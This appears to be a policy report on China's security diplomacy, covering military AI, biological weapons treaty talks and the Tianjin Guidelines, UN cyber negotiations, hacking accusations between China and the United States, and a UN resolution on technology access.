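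The authors expected AI to transform warfare and give China a chance to catch up with the United States, but many thought the PLA was still behind. They described poor military data, weak sensors, insecure networks and inadequate testing. Many also had misgivings about using AI that commanders could not trust. They feared it might start or escalate a war, kill civilians, attack China's own troops or perform badly in combat.

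The authors wrote these articles for other Chinese experts, so they had little reason to reassure foreigners. But Bresnick does not claim that the articles influenced the PLA. Many authors had no access to secret programmes, and censorship may have removed harsher criticism. He also counted some recommendations as signs of a weakness, because openly criticising the PLA can damage a career, but an author who recommended better testing might have been describing a known failure or just giving routine advice.

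Yuan's 2026 brief shows that Chinese analysts are also concerned about nuclear war. They worry that AI could shorten the time for decisions, misread a situation because of poor data, or be hacked. In a crisis, neither side could easily predict what the other's AI would recommend. Autonomous systems that can find and track nuclear forces are a further danger, because a country that fears losing its missiles in a first strike has a reason to launch them early.

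It is harder to tell whether Chinese doubts have grown since Bresnick's study. Most of the Chinese articles Yuan cites on nuclear dangers date from 2019 to 2022, roughly the same period. Several newer ones, from 2025 and 2026, discuss how AI can improve command decisions or how American military AI threatens China. This could mean attention has moved from reliability to competition, but a few citations in one brief are not a representative sample.

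### Restraint in words, development in practice

Chinese diplomats tell other countries not to seek absolute advantage through AI, while the PLA tries to use AI to overtake the United States. These positions are compatible if "absolute" means a lead so large that no other country can feel safe. But China has not said how large a lead would count as absolute, and armies are unlikely to admit that they want one.

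Some critics might conclude that China uses diplomacy to slow its rivals while it catches up. The demand that major powers give up absolute advantage most constrains whoever is ahead. China also protects its own freedom by asking countries to show restraint while "enhancing their legitimate defense capabilities". The timing of its decisions also fits this interpretation. China endorsed the modest 2023 text but refused the longer ones that followed, and Jin's argument for the 2026 refusal was partly that China was catching up.

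But if this was the plan, China pursued it badly. The United States endorsed the Seoul blueprint, so China could have signed it and then accused Washington of breaking it. The 2025 submission also proposes no inspections and no limits on the American programmes that most worry Chinese analysts. According to Yuan, these analysts fear that American AI will find China's nuclear launch sites and improve American missile defences. General appeals for restraint are unlikely to slow the Pentagon, especially under an American government that rejects even voluntary texts.

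The other explanation is that any major power with strong rivals builds weapons while negotiating, because it can't be sure that others will stop but also has reason to fear accidents and surprise attacks. The Chinese experts' worries suggest that China's interest in safer military AI is at least partly real. The United States behaved similarly in 2024, when it signed the Seoul blueprint while developing its own military AI. Britain and France also opposed the UN resolution on nuclear command, although Australia said the text supported commitments that they, China and the United States had already made.

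This explanation fits the evidence better, but almost any mixture of weapons programmes and diplomacy would be consistent with it. It doesn't explain why China accepted a UN process on military AI that the United States and Russia opposed. Rivalry also doesn't always keep a government engaged in diplomacy, since the United States was still competing with China when it turned against the UN resolution in 2025 and the summit declaration in 2026.

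## Biosecurity and the Tianjin Guidelines

Unlike military AI, biological weapons are already banned by treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) took effect in 1975 and has 189 parties, including China and the United States, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026). But the BWC has no inspectors, and its main rule depends on purpose. A state may keep a dangerous microbe or toxin for medicine or protection, but not for attack. A laboratory that studies anthrax to make a vaccine can look much like one that studies it to make a weapon.

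China supports both the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a voluntary code for scientists, and a binding protocol that would let outsiders verify whether states obey the Biological Weapons Convention. The GSI concept paper recommends the guidelines but never mentions the protocol, even though China was asking for it before launching the GSI.

### Who wrote the guidelines

The guidelines began as a Chinese proposal. Experts at Tianjin University drafted a model code of conduct for biologists, which China and Pakistan offered to the BWC's parties in 2016. In 2018 the university co-hosted an international workshop on the code, where a former chair of the treaty's meetings suggested naming it after the city.

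The final text also had American and international authors. From January 2021 the university worked with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, an American research centre, and the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), a network of more than 140 scientific academies. More than 20 scientists from 16 countries discussed the text at two online workshops, according to *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for codes of conduct for scientists* (Wang, Song and Zhang, 2021), a short history by members of the Tianjin team. China's foreign ministry and the US State Department both supported the work while their governments were arguing over the origins of COVID-19.

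The IAP's steering committee endorsed the guidelines on behalf of the member academies on 7 July 2021, so the endorsement does not show that each academy adopted them.

### The ten principles

*The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* (2021), a paper by China and Pakistan for the BWC's parties, contains the full text of the guidelines. It defines "scientists" to include people who fund, teach, manage or oversee biological research.

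| Principle | What scientists and institutions should do |
|---|---|
| 1. Ethical standards | Use biology for peaceful purposes and guard against malicious use |
| 2. Laws and norms | Know and obey national and international rules, and help improve them |
| 3. Responsible conduct | Recognise that research could help make weapons, and protect products, data, expertise and equipment from misuse |
| 4. Research participants | Protect the welfare of the people and animals they study |
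| 5. Research management | Consider security at every stage, and set up oversight and rules for handling risks |
| 6. Education and training | Train staff in the rules, with regular teaching on ethics |
| 7. Publication | Balance the benefits of publishing results against the risk of misuse |
| 8. Public engagement | Explain the benefits and risks of research, and respond to public concerns |
| 9. Institutions | Monitor and reduce risks, and keep facilities from harmful use |
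| 10. International cooperation | Share good practice and offer expertise when a biological threat appears |

### An experiment on a bird flu virus

Suppose a university team plans to alter a bird flu virus and test whether the new version spreads more easily between mammals. The results might help health officials recognise a dangerous strain early. But the altered virus could escape, or someone could copy the method to cause an outbreak.

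Under principles 2 and 5 of the Tianjin Guidelines, the team should check the law and identify the risks before it starts. A careful team would also ask whether it could answer the same question with a weakened virus, although the guidelines do not mention that option. The university should have its own system for overseeing the work. The experiment's funders share these duties because the guidelines count them as scientists.

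During the experiment, the team should use trained staff, look after the animals, and control access to the virus and the data. Before publishing, the researchers and the journal should weigh the benefits against the possible harm. They might describe the warning signs that health officials need and leave out the details of how to make the virus.

However, the guidelines do not forbid the experiment. They set no level of danger at which a team must stop, and they do not require approval from anyone outside the university. Two universities could review the same plan with equal care and reach opposite decisions.

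The guidelines also focus on deliberate misuse. They call preventing unintentional harm "equally important" but give little advice on it. In this experiment, an accident could easily be the greater danger, so national laboratory safety rules would matter more than the guidelines.

### What a voluntary code can do

Laboratories do not have to adopt the Tianjin Guidelines or report on their compliance, and they face no penalty for ignoring them. China and Pakistan encourage institutions to adapt the text to their own situation, which makes adoption easier but lets them choose which parts to follow.

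A voluntary code can still be useful. Many biologists have never considered how someone might misuse their work, and a country without biosecurity rules could base its own on this text. Journals or funders could make parts of it a condition of publication or funding. The World Health Organization (WHO) has also incorporated the guidelines into its guidance on the life sciences, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry.

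A terrorist group or a government running a secret weapons programme would ignore such a code. China also has a binding biosecurity law, in force since April 2021, that prohibits developing, making or possessing biological weapons. But a national law cannot reassure other countries that suspect the government itself.

### A treaty without inspectors

The BWC's parties have tried to make up for the lack of inspections with yearly reports on subjects such as high-security laboratories, outbreaks and defence research. Each government writes its own report, and nobody has the authority to check it on site.

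In the 1990s governments began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not detect cheating and would expose American biodefence work and company secrets. The first objection is serious, because a small weapons programme could share a building with legitimate research. But visits would make cheating riskier and give an innocent country a way to respond to suspicions.

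China says it regretted the failure. In September 2021 its disarmament ambassador expressed hope that the next review conference would restart the negotiations (CGTN, 2021). China has since linked the GSI to the same demand. Ambassador Shen Jian cited the GSI and the Global Governance Initiative, and called verification "the most effective means" of ensuring compliance (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*, 2025). In November 2025 the ministry asked for a legally binding protocol with "an effective verification mechanism" (*Remarks at the Opening Ceremony of the Second Regional Workshop*, 2025).

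China's support for a protocol is firmer than its position on autonomous weapons, where it wants to wait for conditions to mature. But China risks little by supporting a protocol while American opposition makes one unlikely. The ministry's summary of its working paper on verification also leaves out the hardest details, such as which military sites inspectors could enter and how much warning they would have to give. China's support will be easier to judge if China answers those questions.

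The American position has also shifted a little. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC and develop an AI system for verification. He did not offer to reopen the protocol, and American diplomats in Geneva were still questioning the words "legally-binding" the following August.

### The working group since 2022

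The BWC's review conference set up a working group in December 2022 to find ways to strengthen the treaty, including "possible legally-binding measures". CGTN (2022) reported that China welcomed the decision and that its foreign ministry spokesperson linked it to the GSI. The group decides by consensus. It failed to finish its report in December 2025, so the chair called an extra session for February 2026, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025).

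By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of the text. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the researcher Richard Guthrie, describes two main proposals: a body to review new science and another to help countries cooperate on peaceful biology. The draft provides for another working group on verification. Even if governments adopt the whole report, they will have agreed to more talks on verification without creating any inspectors.

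Guthrie names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, while most others broadly supported the draft. China was therefore not the main obstacle, but it did defend its own interests, including on technology transfers. It wanted a clause on national rules to mention Article X, the treaty's promise of peaceful cooperation, and explained that the United States had just proposed a line stressing the value of transfer controls, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, 2026).

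The other was the Tianjin Guidelines. The United States had favoured endorsing them at the 2022 conference, but by December 2025 it would not accept a paragraph that endorsed them without mentioning other guidelines, according to CBW Events' *The opening day of the Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). In August 2026 the United States proposed deleting the reference. Iran suggested that the group merely "take note" of the guidelines. China replied that it had already moved from "endorse" to "acknowledge" and would not weaken the wording further.

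Little in the guidelines would be hard for either country to accept, and an American centre had helped write them. CBW Events attributes the American reversal to political change in Washington. China's association with the text may also have contributed, and if so, including the guidelines in one of Xi's initiatives could have made agreement harder. But the evidence doesn't establish this, because the United States still supported the guidelines in 2022, after the GSI's launch.

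The group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned delegates that the treaty still had no way to verify compliance and that AI was making biological weapons easier to develop, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). In August, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference predicted that the whole process might "implode" without an agreement.

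### American accusations about Chinese research

The US State Department (2025) assesses that China had an offensive biological weapons programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, several years after it joined the BWC in 1984. It names production sites in Beijing and Lingbao, and says China has never disclosed the programme or shown that it destroyed what was left. It also reports that in 2024 Chinese military medical institutions researched toxins and biotechnology that could have weapons uses. China's yearly reports omit its research on marine toxins.

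These findings are weaker than the ones on Russia and North Korea, which the department accuses of running offensive programmes now. It says only that some of China's current activities raise "concerns". Toxin research can also lead to medicines and antidotes, so its purpose matters, but the public report contains little evidence about it. The department adds that China can probably use publicly available AI tools for work related to biological weapons, which must also be true of many other countries with good laboratories.

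China's foreign ministry says the country has always met its obligations and has submitted a report every year since 1989. Submitting reports every year does not resolve a complaint about what they leave out. But if China never had a programme, as its reports imply, it cannot prove that it dismantled one. China and the United States used to discuss such questions regularly, but an American official told The Washington Times (2024) that China had been postponing those talks since 2020.

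### Chinese accusations about American laboratories

China makes its own accusations. In October 2021 it issued a joint statement with Russia complaining that the United States had more than 200 biological laboratories abroad and ran them without enough openness. After invading Ukraine, Russia claimed that American-funded laboratories there were developing biological weapons. In November 2022 China was the only Security Council member to vote with Russia for an investigation, though supporting one did not require China to accept the claim. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

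The United States responds that the laboratories belong to their host countries, and that the Pentagon pays for equipment and training so they can detect outbreaks and store dangerous samples safely. UN disarmament officials said they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine.

The evidence for weapons work is therefore poor, but it is reasonable to ask for more openness about military-funded laboratories. Russia has proposed adding overseas military laboratories to the BWC's yearly reports, and in August 2026 the working group was still discussing how to handle such proposals. Such a rule would be more useful than the accusations if it also covered Chinese and Russian military research.

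### Data on the origins of COVID-19

The third dispute is about the origin of COVID-19, which matters whether or not the virus was a weapon. In June 2025 a WHO expert group concluded that the available evidence favoured spread from animals, but the group could not rule out a laboratory leak. The WHO said China had not supplied hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, fuller details of animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about work and safety at the city's laboratories.

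China had responded in a white paper two months earlier, saying that it had shared its data openly, received WHO experts in Wuhan, and become the target of an American political campaign. It wanted the next stage of the search to take place in the United States.

A general claim of openness does not supply the specific items on the WHO's list. The missing records cast doubt on how China would treat a BWC inspection team, which would want many of the same things, including access to laboratories and records of the research done there. The missing records are not evidence of a leak, since a government might also withhold them to avoid blame for an outbreak that began at an animal market.

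### AI, made-to-order DNA and mirror life

AI could increase biological risk in two main ways. A chatbot might help someone with little training plan laboratory work, and specialised models might design microbes or toxins that do not exist in nature. In August 2026, the working group's Brazilian chair told delegates about recent reports that scientists had used AI to design new viruses.

Chinese officials now acknowledge the problem, though mostly in general terms. In November 2025 the foreign ministry listed the combination of AI and biotechnology among developments that bring "new security risks". Chinese technical experts have been more specific. In September 2025 an influential standards body published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which added the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The GSI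 concept paper had not connected AI with such weapons.

The most detailed proposals come from outside government. In February 2026 the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, published the *CACDA-NTI Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity*, which grew out of unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts. Their requests included technical safeguards on AI tools for biology and shared standards for research that could do both good and harm.

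NTI and CACDA want governments to require screening by companies that make DNA from sequences sent by customers. These companies would compare each order with the sequences of dangerous microbes and check who the customer is. Under a voluntary system, a criminal can look for a company that does not check. An AI-designed virus is only a computer file until someone makes it, so screening could stop a criminal even if the AI model's own safeguards had failed. However, screening may miss a new design that does not resemble any known threat.

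The second request concerns mirror life. Many molecules in living things can take a left-handed or right-handed form, and nature uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but scientists fear that immune systems might fail to recognise it and that natural predators could not control it. NTI and CACDA agree that such organisms "should never be created", and want national and international rules against them.

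Neither organisation can bind its government. The foreign ministry's statements of October and November 2025 and its April 2026 account of the BWC mention neither DNA screening nor mirror life. The joint statement also lets each country adapt screening to its own laws, so Chinese and American rules could differ on which orders to refuse.

### Easier than military AI, within limits

Biosecurity is an easier field for cooperation between China and the United States than military AI when the threat is an accident or a terrorist. A contagious virus could kill people in both countries whoever released it, so neither government gains if the other's laboratories are careless. But each side hopes to use military AI against the other, so the American military has little reason to help the PLA improve its software.

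The record partly supports this. Chinese and American institutions wrote the Tianjin Guidelines together during a very bad year for relations, and their experts have since agreed on DNA screening and mirror life. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a participant in seven years of unofficial talks on AI and security also describes shared concern about AI-enabled biological risks. But most of this agreement is among experts or about voluntary measures, and in 2026 the two governments could not agree on whether to "acknowledge" the guidelines.

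Limits on biological weapons may be no easier to verify than limits on military AI when each side suspects the other's government. An army can hide a small biological programme inside a hospital or vaccine institute, much as it can hide the settings of its targeting software. The treaty banning biological weapons has not solved this problem, because governments have failed for 25 years to agree on inspections.

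Mandatory DNA screening is a more promising next step because China and the United States could each require it under their own laws, without opening any military laboratory to foreigners. Each would be somewhat safer even if the other delayed.

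## Cyberspace rules and hacking accusations

No treaty specifically covers cyberattacks by governments. They are subject only to general international law, such as the UN Charter, and eleven voluntary norms that states agreed on at the UN. China wants a new binding agreement. The United States and its allies accuse Chinese hackers of hiding inside their power, water and telephone networks, and China accuses American agencies of doing much the same to Chinese networks.

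### What "information security" covers

Western governments usually write about "cybersecurity", meaning the protection of computers, networks and data from theft, damage and disruption. The thirteenth priority in the GSI concept paper is about "information security", a broader term that Chinese and Russian diplomats have long used and that can cover what people read and say online. The code of conduct that China, Russia and others submitted to the UN in 2011 asked states to help curb information that undermines other countries' political, economic and social stability. A government could use such a rule against a foreign newspaper's report on corruption, even if no hacking was involved.

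The concept paper does not call for controls on speech. In the clause on information security, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs proposes cooperation on data security, "various cyber threats" and digital governance, without mentioning content. The ministry uses the word "cybersecurity" elsewhere in the paper. "Information security" is a broader term that leaves room for controls on speech, which China has at home, but the clause is not evidence that China expected the GSI's supporters to adopt them.

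The wider meaning still comes up at the UN. In July 2026 Cuba listed fake news spread for political purposes among the threats to states, according to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript. Iran added "cognitive operations" the next day, according to another United Nations transcript. Western governments and their partners also worry about disinformation, and Ukraine accused Russia of it during the same session. Portugal suggested a way to separate the two concerns, according to the United Nations transcript on international law. It accepted that states may fight disinformation campaigns by identifying artificial behaviour, but said they must protect free expression across borders, including anonymous expression. Under this approach, officials could remove fake accounts that all post the same message, but could not silence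 a real person for posting it.

The main document behind the clause is the Global Initiative on Data Security, which Wang Yi proposed on 8 September 2020, according to DigiChina's *Translation*. The United Nations copy asks states to keep technology supply chains open and to oppose both mass surveillance of other states and cyber activities that damage those states' critical infrastructure or steal important data from it. Wang also said China would not ask its companies to hand over data held abroad in breach of other countries' laws, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

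### From working groups to a permanent forum

The UN took up the subject in 1998. Small groups of government experts wrote the eleven norms, one of which asks states not to damage each other's critical infrastructure. Two open-ended working groups, which every UN member could join, then continued the talks. The second ended in July 2025 with a consensus to create a permanent body, the Global Mechanism.

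According to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*, the new body meets in full every year for four years, holds a review conference in the fifth, and then repeats the cycle. Two smaller groups discuss specific threats and how to help countries with less expertise. Decisions need consensus, so any government can block them.

China wanted this body to write new rules as well as carry out the old ones. Wang Lei, the foreign ministry's coordinator for cyber affairs, compared two models in *Remarks by Mr. Wang Lei, Head of Chinese Delegation* (2025). Under the UN programme against illegal small arms, he said, countries already agree on the goal and only have to act. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) created rules from nothing, and its review meetings strengthen them. Wang thought the cyber talks were more like the NPT. But the NPT's rules are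 legally binding and the cyber norms are not, so he was assuming a legal status that China still has to win for them.

Wang named three priorities: data security, supply chains and evidence for attribution (identifying who carried out an attack). All three matter to China because foreign governments have restricted its technology companies on security grounds and regularly accuse it of hacking. A rule requiring accusers to publish strong evidence would protect innocent states from false charges, but it would also protect guilty ones, because intelligence agencies rarely reveal how they identified a hacker.

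At the first full session, held in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026, China spent much of its effort on procedure. It objected to letting the chair choose topics for the smaller groups based on which had more support, saying this would turn consensus into a kind of voting. It added that an informal meeting was "not a blank check".

Governments also argued about which outside experts could attend. Any state could block an organisation without giving a reason, and EU Cyber Direct reports that objections blocked 50 of the 92 that applied. Britain complained that specialists from the University of Exeter were among those excluded. Wang Lei had defended the right to object a year earlier, arguing that some organisations spread disinformation for foreign governments and that a state should not have to hold consultations after objecting. The exclusions probably deprive the talks of technical knowledge,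 since companies run most of the networks under discussion and often find the intruders first.

### Existing law or a new treaty

Almost every government accepts that international law applies online, but they disagree over whether that law and the voluntary norms are enough. Russia pressed in July for legally binding agreements, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by the Russian association NAMIB. Russia has also proposed a convention on "international information security", and China told the United Nations session that it could be "a very good basis for discussion". Iran, Cuba and Venezuela also want binding rules. Cuba argued that voluntary norms let states escape responsibility for unlawful acts.

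South Korea and Israel said no new treaty was needed because existing law already applies, and Ireland called new binding rules premature. France thought only a few countries saw a treaty as a priority, and complained that its strongest supporters were violating existing law. Other governments were more open to new rules. Brazil said specific binding rules might become necessary and would not conflict with current law. Kiribati, whose three delegates also handle its cyber defence at home, was willing to consider new obligations later but wanted help understanding the existing ones first.

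Western governments have worked to keep treaty negotiations off the agenda. According to Global Partners Digital (2025), diplomats dropped a plan for a separate group on international law in 2025 after the United States and some European states worried that it would give treaty proposals a platform. The working group's final report still disappointed Western governments. Digital Watch reports that its references to international humanitarian law (the laws of war) were cut, while proposals for new conventions remained.

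China is more cautious about applying the laws of war to cyberspace than about adopting a new treaty. It told the July session that applying these laws online "must be handled with greater prudence", because it is hard to tell civilians from combatants in a cyber conflict, and harder still when technology companies take part. Earlier in the session, a group of 33 states, including Brazil, Egypt and Germany, had argued that applying the laws does not make conflict more likely, and that failing to apply them leaves civilians less protected. The difficulty China raised is real, but a new treaty would also have to define when a company's engineer becomes a lawful target, so the difficulty is a reason to discuss the existing rules in detail.

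### The cybercrime convention

Iran's best argument for a treaty was that governments had just written one, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, though it deals with criminals and police cooperation, not with attacks by states. Russia proposed the convention, and China co-sponsored the 2019 resolution that began the process. During the negotiations, China suggested making it a crime to spread false information that could cause serious social disorder, which fits the broad meaning of information security, but the final text left this out. The General Assembly adopted the convention in December 2024, and China signed it in Hanoi in October 2025.

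Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other groups objected that police can use the convention to obtain electronic evidence about any offence that carries a sentence of at least four years, even if the offence did not involve hacking. In some countries, criticising the government is such an offence. A state may refuse a request that it believes is meant to punish someone for their political opinions, but the convention leaves many safeguards to national law, so two governments that both jail their critics could help each other find them.

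Kiribati drew a different lesson than Iran did. It said its networks "were not one day better defended" after three years of negotiations that had taken up nearly all its small team's time.

### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

Microsoft uses names ending in "Typhoon" for hacking groups that it links to China. In February 2024, American agencies and their partners in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published an advisory on Volt Typhoon. They said the group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States and its territories, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The group mostly used the networks' own administrative tools, which made its activity hard to distinguish from that of ordinary staff.

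The American agencies had investigated some of the break-ins on site. They concluded with high confidence that the hackers were preparing to disrupt services in a crisis, because the targets and methods did not fit ordinary spying. This reasoning is persuasive, since a small water company has few secrets worth five years of effort. The advisory gave less evidence for the link to the Chinese state. It detailed the group's techniques but did not publish the intelligence that tied its members to the government.

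Salt Typhoon looks more like espionage. In August 2025, agencies from the United States and a dozen other countries described intrusions into telecommunications and other networks around the world since at least 2021. They named three Chinese companies, which they said supplied China's intelligence services. Global Times (2025) notes that the US Treasury had already sanctioned one of them, Sichuan Juxinhe. Naming companies makes the accusation easier to test, and agreement among so many governments makes it somewhat more credible, although allies often share the same intelligence.

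China denies both accusations. Its virus response centre claimed in 2024 that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware group. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the US Ganging up with Allies* (2025), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs answered a question about Salt Typhoon by saying that China fights hacking and opposes politically motivated disinformation. The reply did not address the evidence about the three companies.

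American media reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had come close to admitting the infrastructure attacks. At a meeting in December 2024, the officials had allegedly linked the attacks to American military support for Taiwan. The ministry called the report "complete disinformation" in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on U.S. Media's Distorted and False Report* (2025). Without a record of the meeting, outsiders cannot tell who is right.

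In August 2026 the US Justice Department and the FBI seized internet domains belonging to two hacking platforms, which they said a Chinese state-sponsored group called QTFY had used against critical infrastructure. China's foreign ministry said the American statement lacked evidence.

### Chinese accusations against American agencies

China increasingly answers with public accusations of its own. In April 2025 Xinhua named three alleged agents of the US National Security Agency (NSA) and said they had repeatedly attacked China's critical infrastructure and the technology company Huawei, according to *China accuses US of launching 'advanced' cyberattacks, names alleged NSA agents*, a Reuters report republished by Fidelity. Four months later a Chinese industry association described two American operations routed through countries such as Germany and Singapore. It also counted more than 600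 attacks on important Chinese institutions by foreign state-level groups in 2024, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on cases of cyberattacks* (2025).

China's closest counterpart to the Volt Typhoon accusation concerns the National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's official time. Power grids, banks and telephone networks need precise time signals. Feng (2026), in *China rejects US cyber smear; experts, firms expose persistent US APT attacks*, writes that China's Ministry of State Security claimed in October 2025 to have solid evidence that the NSA had attacked the centre. The foreign ministry says the NSA also placed tools there that could disrupt the centre later, and that Washington has never responded.

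These claims are plausible. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, showed that the agency had broken into Huawei's networks, and the United States openly acknowledges having offensive cyber forces. But China's case depends heavily on its own security services, much as the American case depends on intelligence that outsiders cannot examine. The Chinese accusations also do not disprove the American ones, since both could be true.

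### Hidden access to a power grid

Suppose state A breaks into the network of an electricity company in state B and stays there without switching anything off. It wants to be able to cause blackouts if B ever joins a war against it. B's engineers find the intruder three years later.

Indivisible security, the rule against gaining safety at another state's expense, applies more clearly here than to export controls on computer chips. State A has made itself safer by gaining the ability to black out state B's homes and hospitals whenever it chooses. A could reply that B's forces threatened it first and that the hidden access deters them. American media attributed roughly this argument to Chinese officials over Taiwan. But a deterrent only works if the other side knows about it, and B will remove the access as soon as it finds out.

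A's action also leaves both sides less secure. A stolen password can be used for spying or sabotage, so B cannot tell which A intends and has to prepare for sabotage. B may plant access in A's grid in return. In a crisis, each side would have a reason to strike early, before the other found and cut off its access.

China's own rules condemn breaking into another country's infrastructure less clearly than its doctrine does. In its July 2026 position paper on cyber governance, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says no country shall "sabotage" another's critical infrastructure, including energy, transport, water and finance. American agencies say Volt Typhoon broke into the first three. But a state that has broken in and not yet sabotaged anything could claim to have obeyed both this rule and the UN norm against damaging infrastructure. The 2020 data initiative comes closer to covering such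 a case, provided that the intruder stole important data.

The gap matters because each government accuses the other of setting up access to its systems for later use. A rule against entering the control systems of power and water companies for any purpose would close the gap. Each government could look for violations on its own networks without sending inspectors to the other country, although it would still have to prove who the intruder was. China's list is too broad in one respect, because it also protects the defence industry, which armies may normally attack in wartime. Other governments are therefore unlikely to accept it as written.

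### Cyberattacks with AI

Chinese officials spoke about AI and hacking several times in 2026. In March they responded to reports that the Pentagon was talking to leading AI companies about automated reconnaissance of China's power grids. According to the summary of these reports in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), the tools would look for weaknesses to exploit in a conflict. Mao Ning, the ministry's spokesperson, answered that the United States had been setting up ways into Chinese infrastructure even before AI, according to China Daily.

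Wang Lei explained the danger more fully in Geneva in May. In *Remarks of MFA Coordinator for Cyber and Digital Affairs Wang Lei* (2026), he said an American company's new model was exceptionally good at both attack and defence, and that other countries would soon have similar ones. He argued that because AI leaves less time to respond to an attack and attackers are hard to identify, a government could misjudge what was happening and retaliate against the wrong state, or too strongly. Western specialists describe the same risk of accidental conflict.

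Wang also complained that the company had let only a small group of firms and institutions test the model's cyber abilities, which he called "small-circle governance". A limited release can give defenders time to repair flaws before criminals get the same tool, but it helps only those given access. Chinese power companies would have had good reason to want access, though the American company would also have had good reason to refuse them. Wang did not propose another way to release such a model, but he called for "appropriate guardrails" and said China was open to cyber talks with the United States.

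In November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre forecast that China was "highly likely" to use AI routinely for hacking by 2028. According to Xinhua's *China expresses grave concern over speculative accusation brought by UK* (2026), Mao replied that AI-related cyber risks were a global challenge requiring new UN rules. Mao also accused Britain of using old hacking allegations to hold back Chinese AI.

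These statements describe the danger in technical language and assign blame with diplomatic slogans. They mostly do not name the GSI. Wang credited three of Xi's other programmes, including the Global Governance Initiative, and the ministry's *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026) presents the July position paper as a step in carrying out that initiative. The position paper mentions China's "four global initiatives" without naming any of them. Some of the GSI's vocabulary still appears in statements that cite the newer Global Governance Initiative. In October 2025 China's disarmament ambassador condemned "absolute security" and "bloc confrontation" in cyberspace, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry, but credited the Global Governance Initiative with guiding cyber policy.

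China's most concrete proposal on AI in the July paper is to create global standards for testing how risky large models are. The proposal owes little to either initiative. Such tests could show that a model can find and exploit flaws in a power station's software, and a company might then restrict who can use it. But they would not stop a government's own hackers from using the model. China fears that the Pentagon will use AI this way, and Britain has the same fear about China.

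## Access to technology through the UN resolution on peaceful uses

Wang's complaint about "small-circle governance" is part of a larger Chinese argument that rich countries use security as a reason to keep useful technology from everyone else. At the UN, China makes this argument through a General Assembly resolution on the "peaceful uses" of technology, meaning civilian uses such as medicine, energy and industry. China first proposed the resolution in 2021 and brought new versions in 2022, 2024 and 2026. The Assembly adopted all four, but they are not binding.

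The resolution targets export controls, the rules that stop companies from selling certain goods abroad without a licence. China objects to many of these rules when other countries apply them, but has built its own large system of export controls.

### What the resolution asks for

The 2024 version, the UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2024), has three operative paragraphs, the part of a resolution in which the Assembly makes its requests and decisions:

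1. It urges states to promote cooperation on materials, equipment and technology for peaceful purposes, "without prejudice to their non-proliferation obligations". In particular, they should not keep any restrictions "incompatible with the obligations undertaken".
2. It encourages them to continue discussing the subject, and perhaps to write guiding principles.
3. It puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda again for 2026.

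The resolution's first paragraph is the most important, but it requires very little, because states should already have dropped the restrictions it covers, those that break their existing obligations. Washington considers its limits on chip sales lawful, and Beijing says the same of its limits on metals, so both could claim to comply without changing any rules.

The sharper criticism is in the preamble, where the Assembly notes "undue and increasing restrictions" on exports, especially to developing countries, and attempts to impose such restrictions through "non-proliferation control arrangements". It says these arrangements should be open and inclusive, and that universal agreements are a better way to stop the spread of weapons. But it also calls the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons a threat to peace and says nobody should abuse the right to peaceful uses to acquire them.

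Sun Xiaobo, who heads the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, called the peaceful use of science and technology "an inalienable right of all countries under international law", according to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026). The Non-Proliferation Treaty supports this claim for nuclear energy in almost the same words, and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons contain similar promises for their fields. No comparable treaty covers computer chips or AI. The UN resolution extends language that governments agreed for these three kinds of technology to technology in general.

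### Four rounds of voting

The first version narrowly passed the First Committee. According to the United Nations, the Assembly then postponed its own vote to wait for a report on the costs. It adopted the text on 24 December. Any vote counts shown are in the order in favour, against and abstaining.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 3 November: 75–55–43 | 24 December: 78–53–32 |
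| 2022 | 3 November: adopted | 7 December: adopted |
| 2024 | 6 November: 102–53–25 | 2 December: adopted |
| 2026 | 30 October: adopted | 3 December: adopted |

Between 2021 and 2024, yes votes in the committee rose by 27 and abstentions fell by 18, while the number of no votes barely changed. China therefore gained support among countries that had abstained or been absent, but made almost no progress with those that had voted against the resolution. After the final vote in 2026, Xinhua reported that foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun had said the resolution again passed with a high number of votes, but he gave no figure.

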